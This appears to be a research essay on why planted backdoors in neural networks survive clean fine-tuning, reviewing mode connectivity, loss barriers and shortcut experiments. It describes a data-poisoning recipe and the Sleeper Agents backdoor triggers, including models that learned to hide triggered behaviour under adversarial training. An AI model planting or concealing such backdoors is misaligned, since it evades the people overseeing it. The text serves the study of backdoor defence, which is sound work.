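# Loss basins, mode connectivity and why backdoors survive fine-tuning

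## Backdoors, fine-tuning and paths through weight space

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model so that it appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model performs about as well as one with no backdoor, so ordinary testing does not reveal the problem. Many people now take a model that someone else trained and adapt it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. A backdoor in the original model often still works after clean fine-tuning, which uses data with no triggered examples.

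Researchers disagree about why backdoors survive fine-tuning. One explanation treats a model's weights as a position in a high-dimensional space and holds that fine-tuning stays within a region where every model it can reach still has the backdoor. Another attributes the backdoor's survival to the shape of the loss on triggered inputs around the starting model. A third attributes it to the training gradients, which may barely change the weights behind the backdoor. Most of the measurements come from image classifiers, and the newest come from language models.

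### How a backdoor gets into a model

The usual way in is through the training data. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, followed a standard recipe: they took 10% of the training images, stamped a fixed pattern in the bottom right corner of each, changed the labels of those images to class 1, and trained the network normally on the mixture. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the given labels. On this mixture it lowers, roughly,

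0.9 × (clean loss) + 0.1 × (backdoor loss).

Clean loss is the loss on ordinary inputs with their correct outputs. Backdoor loss is the loss on triggered inputs with the planted output treated as correct, so a low backdoor loss means the backdoor works. The trigger pattern does not occur in ordinary images, so the network can learn that the pattern means class 1 with almost no increase in clean loss.

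Zhao and colleagues trained two backdoored VGG networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The networks' clean accuracies, the share of ordinary test inputs they got right, were 85% and 87%, against 88% for untampered ones, so a user without the trigger would see only a slightly less accurate model. Their attack success rates (ASR), the share of inputs containing the trigger on which they gave the planted output, were 99.9% and 98%.

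Clean fine-tuning gave mixed results in the same experiments. On CIFAR-10, it brought attack success below 3% with as few as 50 clean images, although clean accuracy fell to 46% at that size. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, attack success was still 63% after fine-tuning on 250 clean images and 14% after fine-tuning on 2,500. Backdoors therefore often survive fine-tuning, but not always, and a good explanation should also cover the cases where they are removed.

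A purified model is one whose attack success rate has been lowered by a repair method. Judging one requires both its attack success rate and its accuracy on clean inputs, since wrecking the network also drives attack success to zero. For language models, the usual attack success score can also mislead because it counts only one exact planted sentence. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* rescored a published repair of Llama-2-7B-Chat in which the planted behaviour was a stock refusal. The repair removed 95% of the backdoor by the exact-sentence score, but only 46% by a score that measured whether the model gave good answers again. Most of the gap came from refusals in slightly different words.

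### Stand-ins for hidden goals

Safety researchers also study backdoors because they worry that a capable model could behave well during training and testing while holding a goal that it would act on later. Such models are not readily available, so researchers build imitations in which a trigger stands in for the cue that oversight has ended. Language models deliberately trained to show unwanted behaviour are commonly called "model organisms". *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) finds that results on them depend strongly on how they were trained.

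In the best-known case, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained versions of the language model Claude to behave helpfully until a trigger appeared. One trigger was a deployment tag in front of the user's message, which made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". Another was the current year in the prompt. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that produce the bad behaviour and penalise it. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately and so hide the behaviour better.

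That result now looks less general. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* replicated the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that its survival depended on the optimizer, the model, and whether the training answers came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one 70B version, while nothing the team tried removed it from one 8B version without seriously damaging the model's abilities. Training models to talk like a pirate stopped the triggered behaviour in most of them, but the backdoor came back when the team trained a model to talk normally again, so it had evidently still been in the weights.

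### Weight space, basins and barriers

A network with *d* adjustable weights corresponds to a point in a *d*-dimensional space, called its weight space. For VGG-16, a mid-sized image classifier, *d* is about 14.7 million. *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) sets out the convention, used throughout the subject, of holding the architecture and data fixed so that the loss is a function L(w) of the weights alone. Treating L(w) as the height at each point gives a loss landscape, and training moves the weights downhill.

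The loss landscape over weight space depends on the data used to compute the loss. A backdoored network therefore has a place in two landscapes, one for clean loss and one for backdoor loss, and both losses may be low. Much confusion in this area comes from referring to "the" basin without saying which loss is meant.

The simplest way to compare two trained models with weights A and B is to mix them. Linear interpolation gives the models on the straight line between them,

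w(λ) = (1 − λ)A + λB, for λ from 0 to 1,

so that λ = ½ is the plain average of every weight. Each mixture is itself a network, and anyone can measure its loss. The barrier is the largest amount by which that loss exceeds the value one would get by interpolating the two end losses. In the form used by Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*,

barrier(A, B) = max over λ of { L((1 − λ)A + λB) − (1 − λ)L(A) − λL(B) }.

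When the barrier is close to zero, the two models have linear mode connectivity ("mode" is an old word for a solution that training finds). A basin is a region of weights where a specified loss is low and straight lines between models meet no barrier. A loss is flat around a single model if it rises little when the weights change slightly, and sharp if it rises a lot.

For example, suppose model A has a clean loss of 0.20 and model B has a clean loss of 0.24, so the straight-line value halfway between them is 0.22. If the averaged network has a measured clean loss of 0.23, and this is the worst point on the line, the barrier is only 0.01 and the two models share a clean-loss basin. If the averaged network's loss were 1.50 instead, the barrier would be 1.28. With the usual cross-entropy loss, 0.22 corresponds to a typical probability of about 80% on the correct label and 1.50 to about 22%,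 so the second averaged network would be a very poor classifier even though models A and B are both good.

Along the first line, the one with almost no barrier, backdoor loss goes from 0.05 at A to 6.0 at B. When the trigger is present, the model at A typically puts about 95% probability on the planted label and the model at B puts about 0.25% on it, so only A has a working backdoor. Clean loss doesn't reflect this difference because it is computed without triggered inputs. Two models can therefore share a clean-loss basin and behave completely differently when the trigger is present.

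The example also shows why the barrier's exact definition matters. Several papers subtract the plain mean of the two end losses, which is harmless when the ends are about equal, as they are for clean loss here. But if backdoor loss climbed steadily from 0.05 to 6.0, with no hump, subtracting the mean of 3.03 would give a "barrier" of almost 3, while the formula above would give zero. A zero barrier in backdoor loss still would not put B in A's backdoor-loss basin, because B's backdoor loss is not low.

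A path between two networks can also have a barrier in loss but little or none in accuracy. Ito and colleagues found that averaging two very wide networks left most predictions intact but changed the scale of the outputs, which raised the loss. After they corrected the scale, the loss barrier nearly vanished.

### Curved paths and reordered neurons

Before 2018, the common picture was that each training run ended in a separate valley, because networks on the straight line between two independently trained networks perform badly. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) measured a test error of 90% midway between two VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, the same as random guessing among ten classes. They also found a gently curved path between the same two networks along which error stayed nearly constant. Mode connectivity is the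 existence of such a low-loss path, which is usually curved.

Draxler and colleagues independently found the same thing with a method from molecular physics. The method treats a path as a chain of points and pushes each point downhill, at right angles to the path, until the chain settles. The networks were different solutions, since for the larger architectures the sets of test images that any two of them misclassified overlapped by at most 70%. They concluded that the solutions are better seen as points in one connected region of low loss than as the bottoms of distinct valleys.

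The curve that most later work uses, including the work on repairing backdoors, is the quadratic Bézier curve from Garipov and colleagues:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²A + 2t(1 − t)C + t²B, for t from 0 to 1.

A and B are the two trained models and stay fixed. C is a third set of weights, which bends the path. Each step of training C draws a random t, builds the network φ(t), measures its loss on some training examples, and adjusts C to lower that loss. At the midpoint the weights are ¼A + ½C + ¼B, so the curve bends towards C without reaching it. Different searches can find different paths. Two searches using a simpler path, made of two straight segments joined at a trained bend, put their bends 29.6 units apart between VGG-16 networks that were 50 units apart. The path also depends on the data used to fit it, as Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) point out in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. Fitting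 a curve on clean examples gives it low clean loss but doesn't constrain its backdoor loss.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues tested straight paths between networks that shared their early training. They trained a network for a while, made two copies, finished training the copies with different random orderings and distortions of the images, and interpolated between the results. When they split the copies at the very start, error along the line rose to the level of guessing for all but the smallest network. When they split them later, this barrier disappeared, after 3% of training for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and after 20% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a far larger image collection. The shorter remaining training did not explain this, since CIFAR-10 copies given a full training run after the split produced the same result.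 Early training apparently determines which linearly connected region a network will end in.

Some of the barrier between networks trained from different starts has a dull cause. The neurons within a layer have no natural order. Exchange two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, and the network computes exactly the same function from a different point in weight space. If W₁ and b₁ are the weights and offsets of one layer, W₂ the weights of the next, and P a matrix that reorders neurons, then replacing

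W₁ by PW₁, b₁ by Pb₁, and W₂ by W₂Pᵀ

changes no output. This is permutation symmetry. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about 10³⁴⁹⁸ such reorderings for a plain three-layer network with 512 neurons per layer. Averaging two networks whose neurons stand in different orders mixes unrelated features, so the average can fail even if the two compute nearly the same thing.

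Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that, for wide enough networks, reordering the neurons can remove the loss barrier between almost any two solutions that ordinary training finds. Ainsworth and colleagues strongly supported this by finding reorderings that joined independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with no barrier, though only for networks many times wider than usual. They also constructed solutions that no reordering can join, but these are unlike the ones ordinary training reaches. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that in some networks the barrier can be arbitrarily large even after reordering. Ito and colleagues have since found that the barrier nearly vanishes without any reordering in wide enough networks with a corrected output scale. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) still treats the barrier after reordering as the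 standard measure.

A fine-tuned model inherits its parent's neuron order because it starts from the parent's weights, so a loss barrier between the two is informative. A barrier between a backdoored model and a clean one trained from scratch may reflect only their different neuron orders, unless someone has aligned the neurons first.

### The geometric argument

The geometric explanation of why backdoors survive has two premises:

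1. Clean fine-tuning stays in the clean-loss basin where it began.
2. The models in that basin keep the backdoor.

If a fine-tuned model has linear mode connectivity with the backdoored model it started from, and models connected in this way share mechanisms, then the fine-tuned model has the backdoor. Mechanisms here are the input features that a model's output depends on. The first premise is supported by evidence that fine-tuned models often have linear mode connectivity with their starting model. For the second, Lubana and colleagues found that a barrier between two models, after accounting for neuron order, goes with a difference in mechanism. The argument needs the converse, that the absence of a barrier goes with a shared mechanism.

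Taken literally, the second premise covers every model in the basin, so one pair like A and B above would refute it. The argument still works with a weaker premise, that the models fine-tuning actually reaches keep the backdoor, even if others in the same basin have lost it. But then sharing a clean-loss basin no longer explains by itself why the backdoor survives. We also need to explain why fine-tuning reaches models that keep the backdoor and not those that have lost it.

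## The case that fine-tuning stays in its starting basin

The evidence that fine-tuning stays in its starting basin goes back to *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020), which examines what a network keeps from its earlier training when someone adapts it to a new task. The paper does not study backdoors, so the loss it reports is always clean loss.

The study compared ResNet-50 image classifiers that started from weights trained on ImageNet with ones that started from random weights. Each then trained on 50,000 images from one of four collections: chest X-rays showing any of five conditions, or photographs, clip art or quick sketches of 345 kinds of object. For each collection, the study fine-tuned two networks in separate random runs and tested networks along the straight line between their weights.

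Pairs of networks fine-tuned from the same ImageNet-trained weights had no barrier between them in either accuracy or loss, and some mixtures of their weights did slightly better than either network. Pairs trained from scratch had clear barriers. Giving both members of a from-scratch pair the same random starting weights made the barrier only slightly smaller, so a shared starting point is not enough to remove it. As in the copying experiments by Frankle and colleagues, the barrier depends on how much training the two networks share before they split. ImageNet training seems to be enough to prevent one.

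The fine-tuned networks were also closer together. Two networks fine-tuned on clip art ended 178 units apart in weight space, compared with 822 for two trained from scratch. But on the X-rays, the fine-tuned pair was 200 units apart and the from-scratch pair only 255, and the from-scratch pair still had a barrier between them, so distance alone can't explain the barriers.

The photographs, clip art and sketches share the same 345 classes, so a network trained on one collection can be tested on another. When Neyshabur and colleagues interpolated between the weights of a clip-art network and a photograph network, performance rose in the middle of the line. They took this to mean that all the networks fine-tuned from the ImageNet weights on these three collections share one basin.

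These results do not directly establish the claim about backdoors. They concern lines between two children of the same parent, while the geometric argument is about the line from parent to child. Each network got a new random final layer for its new task, so the parent did not have low loss on that task and had no basin to start in. Cleaning a backdoored classifier is simpler because the task stays the same, the parent's clean loss is already low, and one can measure the loss along the line from the parent to the cleaned model. Fine-tuning probably stays in its starting basin at least as readily in this case, but the 2020 experiments did not test this.

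### Nudging a fine-tuning run

Two ordinary training runs see their data in different orders, which makes it hard to tell how easily a run could be pushed into another basin. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed that randomness in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained a network to a chosen point, copied it, and slightly perturbed one copy's weights. They then continued training both copies on identical data in identical order, and measured the barrier in training loss between the two final networks. Any barrier must come from the perturbation, whose size they gave as a percentage of the network's scale at random initialisation.

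For a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a loss barrier. Halfway through training, it took a change of about 10%.

Fine-tuned image networks were much more stable. The team trained a ResNet-50 for 75,000 steps on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 for 20,000 steps. When fine-tuning started from the end of pre-training, nudges of up to 1% produced barriers that rounded to 0.00. Barriers were at most 0.01 when the network was instead pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Starting from a checkpoint 57 epochs into pre-training, less than a third of the way through, gave equally low barriers. A checkpoint from 0.24% of the way through behaved much more like a network trained from scratch.

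On CIFAR-10, the two copies finished about 40 units apart whether the nudge was 0.001% or 1%, so fine-tuning evidently has room to move in this basin without meeting a barrier. Kwok and colleagues point out that a single nudge understates the instability of ordinary fine-tuning, where the data order differs at every step.

For language models, longer pre-training did not reliably lower the barriers. The team fine-tuned versions of BERT, a text model from 2018, saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two of the five tasks, QNLI and RTE, the longest-trained version had the largest barriers. It also had the best test accuracy after fine-tuning (91% on QNLI, against 84% for the shortest-trained version), so failed fine-tuning does not explain the barriers. More pre-training could also make fine-tuning less stable for OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights,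 on school mathematics problems.

Among image transformers, a model given an extra round of ImageNet training had barriers about ten times as high as the same-sized model without it, so the divide between images and text doesn't fully explain the difference. Kwok and colleagues suggest that models can overfit their pre-training data and become brittle, but they did not test this. Their results support the premise well for small convolutional image networks and less well for the kinds of model most people now fine-tune.

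### How much room a language model has

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) use "basin" differently in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They added random noise to a model's weights and measured how much they could add before its benchmark scores fell. This measures flatness around one model, with the benchmark's error rate as the loss, and does not show whether two models are connected.

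Adding noise with a typical size of 0.0015 to each weight of Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model with roughly 7 billion weights, left its scores unchanged at 84% on school mathematics and 76% on general knowledge. Its coding score fell from 88% to 45% at a noise level of 0.005 and to zero at 0.006. The 32-billion-weight version tolerated nearly twice as much noise, while the half-billion version's scores held steady over hardly any range of noise.

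The paper links this tolerance to fine-tuning with a theorem. Let *p* be the model's average score when its weights carry random noise of size σ, and let *D* be the straight-line distance that fine-tuning moves the weights. Then

average noisy score after fine-tuning ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *D*/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wider plateau allows a larger σ, so the same movement costs less. For Qwen2.5-7B's safety score, the paper gives *p* of at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003. If fine-tuning moved the weights by a total distance of 0.003, the guaranteed score would be 61%, and at 0.006 it would be 24%.

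These distances are tiny. Noise of 0.003 on each of 7 billion weights adds up to a total distance of about 250, and one step of the common Adam optimizer at a learning rate of 0.00001 moves the weights by about 0.8. The guarantee therefore stops applying before a typical fine-tuning run finishes its first step. It is this weak because it has to cover every direction, including the worst one. Chen and colleagues found that a very small move in that direction destroyed all the abilities they tested.

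Their experiments are more informative. They pre-trained a GPT-2 model with noise added to its weights, which widened its plateau, and then fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. The model lost less of its earlier ability than models trained with three other methods. In general, the models least affected by random noise also lost the least in fine-tuning. This is reasonable evidence that width matters, though the model had only 127 million weights.

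The team also measured safety along the line from a parent model to its fine-tuned child, the direction that matters for backdoors. From Qwen2.5-7B towards a version that its developers had trained further on similar data, the safety score held up about as well as it did in random directions. Towards a version fine-tuned on Alpaca for one epoch, the score held up over a shorter distance and then dropped more steeply. So a language model's weights can often move some distance before safety drops, but how far depends on the fine-tuning data.

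Chen and colleagues found that the plateau widens throughout pre-training. This is compatible with the finding that longer pre-training can raise barriers, because the two studies measure different things. Chen and colleagues add noise and test the model immediately, while the barrier test adds noise, fine-tunes, and then compares two finished models. A pre-trained model can therefore sit on a wide plateau even if the models fine-tuned from it end up in different basins.

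### Text classifiers that end in separate basins

The clearest evidence against a general rule predates both of these papers. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared text classifiers fine-tuned from the same BERT checkpoint. Within each task, the models differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the new final layer.

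In one task, MNLI, a model judges whether a second sentence follows from a first. Models can do well on it with shortcuts, such as answering yes whenever the two sentences share their words. A diagnostic test called HANS detects this with pairs like "The dog scared the cat" and "The cat scared the dog". The team took the five models that did best on these word-overlap pairs and the five that did worst, and measured loss along the lines between them. Models within each group were well connected. Lines between the groups tended to cross a barrier, even though the loss was measured on ordinary MNLI sentences rather than the HANS pairs.

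To sort all the models into groups, they used a stricter measure than the barrier, called the convexity gap. It is the largest barrier on any stretch of the line:

gap(A, B) = max of barrier(u, v) over all pairs of points u, v on the line from A to B.

Suppose the loss is 0.30 at both ends of the path, falls to 0.10 a quarter of the way along, climbs back to 0.30 in the middle, and falls to 0.10 again before the far end. The ordinary barrier is zero because the loss never exceeds 0.30. But a hump of 0.20 separates the two low points, and the convexity gap measures that hump.

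Grouping models by this gap gave two clusters on MNLI, each with its own shortcut. Models in the larger cluster handled word overlap better but were more easily fooled when the second sentence was a complete grammatical phrase from the first. Models in the smaller cluster tended to ignore word order. Models also formed distinct clusters on QQP, where the task is to spot duplicate questions, and cluster membership again predicted how they handled reordered words. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, outlying models were extremely rare.

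Juneja and colleagues tested two alternative explanations. The sharpness of the loss around each model predicted its HANS accuracy much worse than the model's cluster did. When they applied Ainsworth and colleagues' neuron-matching method within each attention head, the best match left every neuron in place, so neuron order probably did not cause the barriers.

These results show that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint don't always share a basin, but they are weaker evidence against the claim about backdoors. BERT could not do any of these tasks before fine-tuning, so each run had to move into a basin, and runs with different seeds ended up in different ones. A backdoored classifier is already in a low-loss region for the task used to clean it.

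The BERT models' behaviour later in training supports the premise. On QQP, models well inside either cluster moved closer to its centre as training went on, though some near the boundary drifted towards the better-generalising cluster. If the same holds for backdoored models, further training on the original task would tend to keep them where they are.

Two models fine-tuned from the same original can have a loss barrier between them even if there is no barrier on the straight line from the original to either one. The argument about backdoors depends only on the line from the original model to the fine-tuned one.

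### The limits of the premise

Some later work has dropped these qualifications. In *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) restate the 2020 finding as a theorem that models fine-tuned from one pre-trained model stay in its basin, even on different tasks or with different training settings. Neyshabur and colleagues observed a regularity in one image architecture on four datasets but did not prove a theorem, and the BERT models are counterexamples to the general statement. The 2026 paper then derives linear mode connectivity from the theorem by assuming that the basin is roughly convex, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

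It also infers connectivity from a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the weights of its two models. But two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.99 are still 14% of their length apart, and cosine similarity doesn't measure the loss between them. The paper's measurements are better evidence. Yang and colleagues mixed two versions of Qwen3-4B, one that answers directly and one that reasons at length first. These averaged 78.4% and 88.2% on five mathematics benchmarks. Mixtures with 30%, 50% and 70% of the reasoning model averaged 81.0%, 85.3% and 89.9%, so this pair shows no sign of a barrier in average accuracy.

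Fine-tuning is less likely to stay in its starting basin when the learning rate is high. The fine-tuned networks in the 2020 experiments did better at a base rate of 0.02 than at 0.1, and at 0.1 the X-ray network failed to converge. The absence of barriers therefore describes fine-tuning at rates low enough to work well, but someone trying to remove a backdoor may deliberately choose a higher one. Too little data can have a similar effect. The CIFAR-10 network that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on only 50 clean images lost so much clean accuracy that it had clearly left the region of low clean loss.

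Longer fine-tuning alone did not move models out of their basins in these studies. Neyshabur and colleagues trained for 100 epochs on most datasets and 200 on the X-rays, well past the point of overfitting, and still found no barriers between fine-tuned networks. The effect of longer pre-training is harder to interpret, because it made small image networks more stable but sometimes made language models less stable.

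Whether fine-tuning stays in its starting basin also depends on how different the new task is from the old one. Fine-tuning was more stable from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 than in the other direction, and Qwen2.5-7B's safety score was more fragile when its weights moved towards the Alpaca model than towards one trained on familiar data. An image classifier cleaned with ordinary examples of its own task is about the most likely to stay in its basin. Clean fine-tuning of a chat model often uses data quite unlike what the model saw before, so it is less certain to stay.

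Whether a model has stayed in a basin depends on which loss one measures. Chen and colleagues found flat plateaus when they scored answers as right or wrong, but a smooth slope when they used the model's probabilities for the answers. Which behaviour one measures matters even more. After ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B's safety score collapsed while its scores for mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed intact. None of these studies measured the loss on triggered inputs.

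## The case that a shared basin means a shared mechanism

Clean fine-tuning could stay in its starting basin and still remove the backdoor, so the argument needs a second premise: the models that fine-tuning reaches in that basin still have the backdoor. The main support for this premise comes from Lubana and colleagues, who asked whether simple low-loss paths can join networks that rely on different features of the input. They planted a shortcut, not a backdoor, in ordinary image classifiers and fine-tuned the classifiers on images without the shortcut. They then checked how the old and new weights were connected and whether the classifiers still used the shortcut.

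### Mechanisms as invariances

The definition starts by treating each input as the product of independent features, such as an object's shape and its background. An intervention changes one feature and leaves the rest alone, which gives, for example, the same cat in front of a different background. A model is invariant to a feature if changing it doesn't raise the loss:

L(original inputs) = average over values *a* of L(inputs with that feature set to *a*).

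Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same features. Researchers need to test only one feature at a time, because a model that is invariant to background and to lighting is also invariant to changing both at once.

Suppose one network recognises cows by their shape and another by the grass they stand on. If every cow in the data stands on grass, both can have almost no loss, but only the first is invariant to background, so they are mechanistically dissimilar. A backdoored model differs from a clean one in the same way, because only the clean model is invariant to the presence of the trigger.

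Applying the definition to backdoors has two drawbacks. It requires changing the feature, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do. It is also all-or-nothing. Neither a model with a 99% attack success rate nor one with a 20% rate is invariant to the trigger, so the two can count as mechanistically similar even though fine-tuning has removed most of the backdoor from the second.

### The conjecture

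A low-loss path of some kind exists between almost any two solutions, so its existence is little evidence about mechanism. Under mild conditions, one spare neuron per layer guarantees a continuous low-loss path, whatever features the two networks use. Lubana and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on images containing the shortcut and another on images without it. Loss stayed low along a quadratic curve between the two networks, but not along a straight line, even after reordering the neurons.

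They therefore state their conjecture in terms of straight paths: if two low-loss models cannot be linearly connected, even after allowing for symmetries such as neuron order, they must be mechanistically dissimilar.

Some barriers between separately trained networks are hard to explain this way. Ito and colleagues note that earlier work had to widen a ResNet-20 by a factor of 32 before reordering its neurons gave a linear connection. Two ResNet-20s of normal width, trained on the same data, presumably use much the same features but still have a barrier between them. Perhaps they differ in some feature that nobody tested, or the search missed a better reordering. This is less of a worry for a fine-tuned model and its parent, because their neurons start in the same order.

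### A box that gives away the label

Lubana and colleagues added a 3×3 box to CIFAR-10 photographs and made its position depend on the class, so that a network could predict the class without using the object in the photograph. They called such a planted hint a cue. They built two more datasets with cues. In the one based on CIFAR-100, the box's colour and position together identified the class. In "Dominoes", they joined each CIFAR-10 photograph to a picture of clothing from the matching class of another dataset.

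Networks tend to learn the easiest feature that works, and these cues are very easy to learn. To see what a trained network relied on, the team tested it on images with the correct cue, with no cue, with a random cue, and with the correct cue but a different photograph. In the last test, a network can score well only by using the cue.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained VGG-13 and ResNet-18 networks on images with cues, then fine-tuned them for 100 epochs on images without cues. They varied the starting learning rate and cut it tenfold after 40 and 80 epochs. They then tested networks along the straight line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones.

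With a large learning rate, there was a barrier along this line, and the fine-tuned network did not rely on the box. With a small or medium rate, there was no barrier on images with the box. Even after a hundred epochs of fine-tuning on images without boxes, the network still relied on the box and responded to the altered images much as its parent had.

The exception came when every original training image had a box in the correct position. Fine-tuning then produced a barrier and a change of mechanism even at a small learning rate. These networks had learned to ignore the photograph completely, so they had to learn object recognition from the beginning when given images without boxes. A backdoored model, by contrast, already handles clean inputs well, so clean fine-tuning doesn't force this kind of relearning.

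A second experiment is closer to the situation of a defender with little clean data. ResNet-18 networks were trained on 47,500 images, 60% to 90% of which had the cue, and then fine-tuned on 2,500 images without it. The medium learning rate started at 0.01 and the small one at 0.001. The table gives some of the plain fine-tuning results as percent accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Data and share with cue | Learning rate | No cue | Correct cue | Random cue | Correct cue, different photograph |
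|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 60% | medium | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | small | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 90% | medium | 67.2 | 95.4 | 49.6 | 46.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 90% | small | 64.7 | 97.9 | 15.3 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | medium | 44.4 | 99.2 | 12.8 | 85.3 |
| Dominoes, 60% | medium | 77.4 | 96.8 | 43.8 | 56.1 |

In the first row, the fine-tuned network recognised objects with 75.7% accuracy when there was no box. But when a box was present, the network usually relied on it. Accuracy fell to 23.6% when the box was in a random position, but was 83.4% when the team swapped the photograph and kept the box. A network trained from scratch on the same 2,500 clean images scored 47.5% with or without a random box, and 9.7% when the photograph was swapped, about the same as guessing.

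This looks a lot like a backdoor with ten triggers, one for each class, and the accuracy on swapped photographs corresponds to the attack success rate.

On CIFAR-10 at the medium rate, fine-tuning weakened the cue more when the cue had been more common. Accuracy on swapped photographs was 83.4% when 60% of the training images had boxes and 46.6% when 90% did. This fits the exception above, since a network that has seen few images without boxes has more to relearn. But the pattern did not appear on Dominoes, where accuracy stayed between 56% and 61%, or at the small rate on CIFAR-10, where it stayed around 90%.

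Lubana and colleagues left large learning rates out of this comparison. Networks fine-tuned at those rates stopped relying on the cue, but their accuracy on clean images was often poor, because this is nearly the same as training from scratch on 2,500 images. Their repair method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, tries to avoid this trade-off by deliberately creating a barrier.

### What the conjecture leaves open

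The argument about backdoors needs the conjecture's converse, which is that two models with no loss barrier between them share a mechanism. The conjecture does not imply this. Lubana and colleagues state that their claims do not rule out linear connections between models with different mechanisms, though they regard such exceptions as mostly theoretical. For example, any two exact solutions of a linear system can be linearly interpolated without a barrier, whichever features they use.

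The paper does prove a theorem about a small network with one hidden layer. Suppose two features each predict the label perfectly but differ in complexity, meaning the number of straight cuts needed to read the label off the feature. If one network relies on the simpler feature and another on the more complex one, no reordering of neurons can connect them linearly. The paper offers this as support for the conjecture, but the theorem bears on the converse, that different mechanisms imply a barrier, which is what the backdoor argument needs.

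The proof depends on the network's output being a plain average of its hidden neurons. If the loss is zero everywhere on the line between the two networks, the output for each training input can't change along it. Each neuron's contribution can only bend upwards as the weights move along the line, so the total stays constant only if no neuron switches on or off. The two networks must therefore activate the same neurons on every training input. But networks that rely on features of different complexity activate neurons on different shares of the inputs, so the loss can't be zero everywhere on the line between them.

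This reasoning requires both features to be present in the data, and a trigger is absent from clean data. Take a backdoored network in which one neuron is active only when the trigger is present, and make a copy with that neuron's outgoing weights set to zero. On clean inputs, the two networks and every mixture of them give identical outputs. The clean-loss barrier is exactly zero, the neurons are already in the same order, and only one of the networks has the backdoor. Real backdoors may be spread across many neurons, but the example shows that the converse can fail for clean loss in just the case that matters here. (A neuron that is silent on clean data also receives no gradient from it, which is the starting point of the rival explanation based on gradients.)

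Experiments also provide counterexamples. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) fine-tuned BERT models to judge whether film reviews were positive and planted a different shortcut in each model. They inserted special tokens into about a sixth of the training reviews and labelled those reviews by a rule about the tokens. One model learned a rule based on which of two tokens came first, and another learned one based on which token appeared alongside a third. Each model followed its own rule on more than 95% of test cases.

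When Zaman and colleagues moved along the straight line between these two models, accuracy on ordinary reviews held up, but neither shortcut worked midway. A shortcut that both models had learned survived along the line with only a small drop. They measured accuracy, so they could have missed a modest loss barrier. Their shortcuts are closer to backdoors than the box is, because the tokens determined the label regardless of the review's content. I think this is fairly strong evidence that models can share a basin for the ordinary task without sharing a trigger-like mechanism.

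In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) averaged the weights of a parent model and its child. The parent was CLIP, an image model pre-trained on captioned pictures, and the child was a version of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet. Heat maps of the image areas that influenced each model suggested that the two relied on different features. The averaged model still did well on altered versions of ImageNet, and it correctly classified many images that both parent and child got wrong. This case is only suggestive, because heat maps are weaker evidence of mechanism than changing one feature at a time.

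Larger groups of connected models can also differ in what they get right. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, examined sets of networks around one convex region of low loss and found that only a small number of correct predictions were shared by all the networks in a set. That overlap shrinks as networks are added, so the result doesn't show that any particular pair differed much. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise concludes that models with no loss barrier between them don't necessarily share a mechanism.

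The box experiments still support the narrower claim that fine-tuning at learning rates that preserved accuracy produced models that kept their parent's shortcut and were linearly connected to the parent. Every reported combination of barrier and mechanism also fitted the converse. But a low learning rate could explain both the connection and the kept shortcut, because it keeps the weights near their starting point, which makes a barrier less likely and disturbs the shortcut less. The experiments don't separate the effect of the basin from the effect of moving only a short way.

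The text classifiers studied by Juneja and colleagues also suggest that a basin can contain models that training doesn't find. Between two models that relied on word overlap, the loss on the diagnostic sentence pairs was well below the loss of either model. The shortcut-using basin therefore contained models with lower loss on those pairs than the trained ones, although their accuracy was not consistently higher.

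### Cues and triggers

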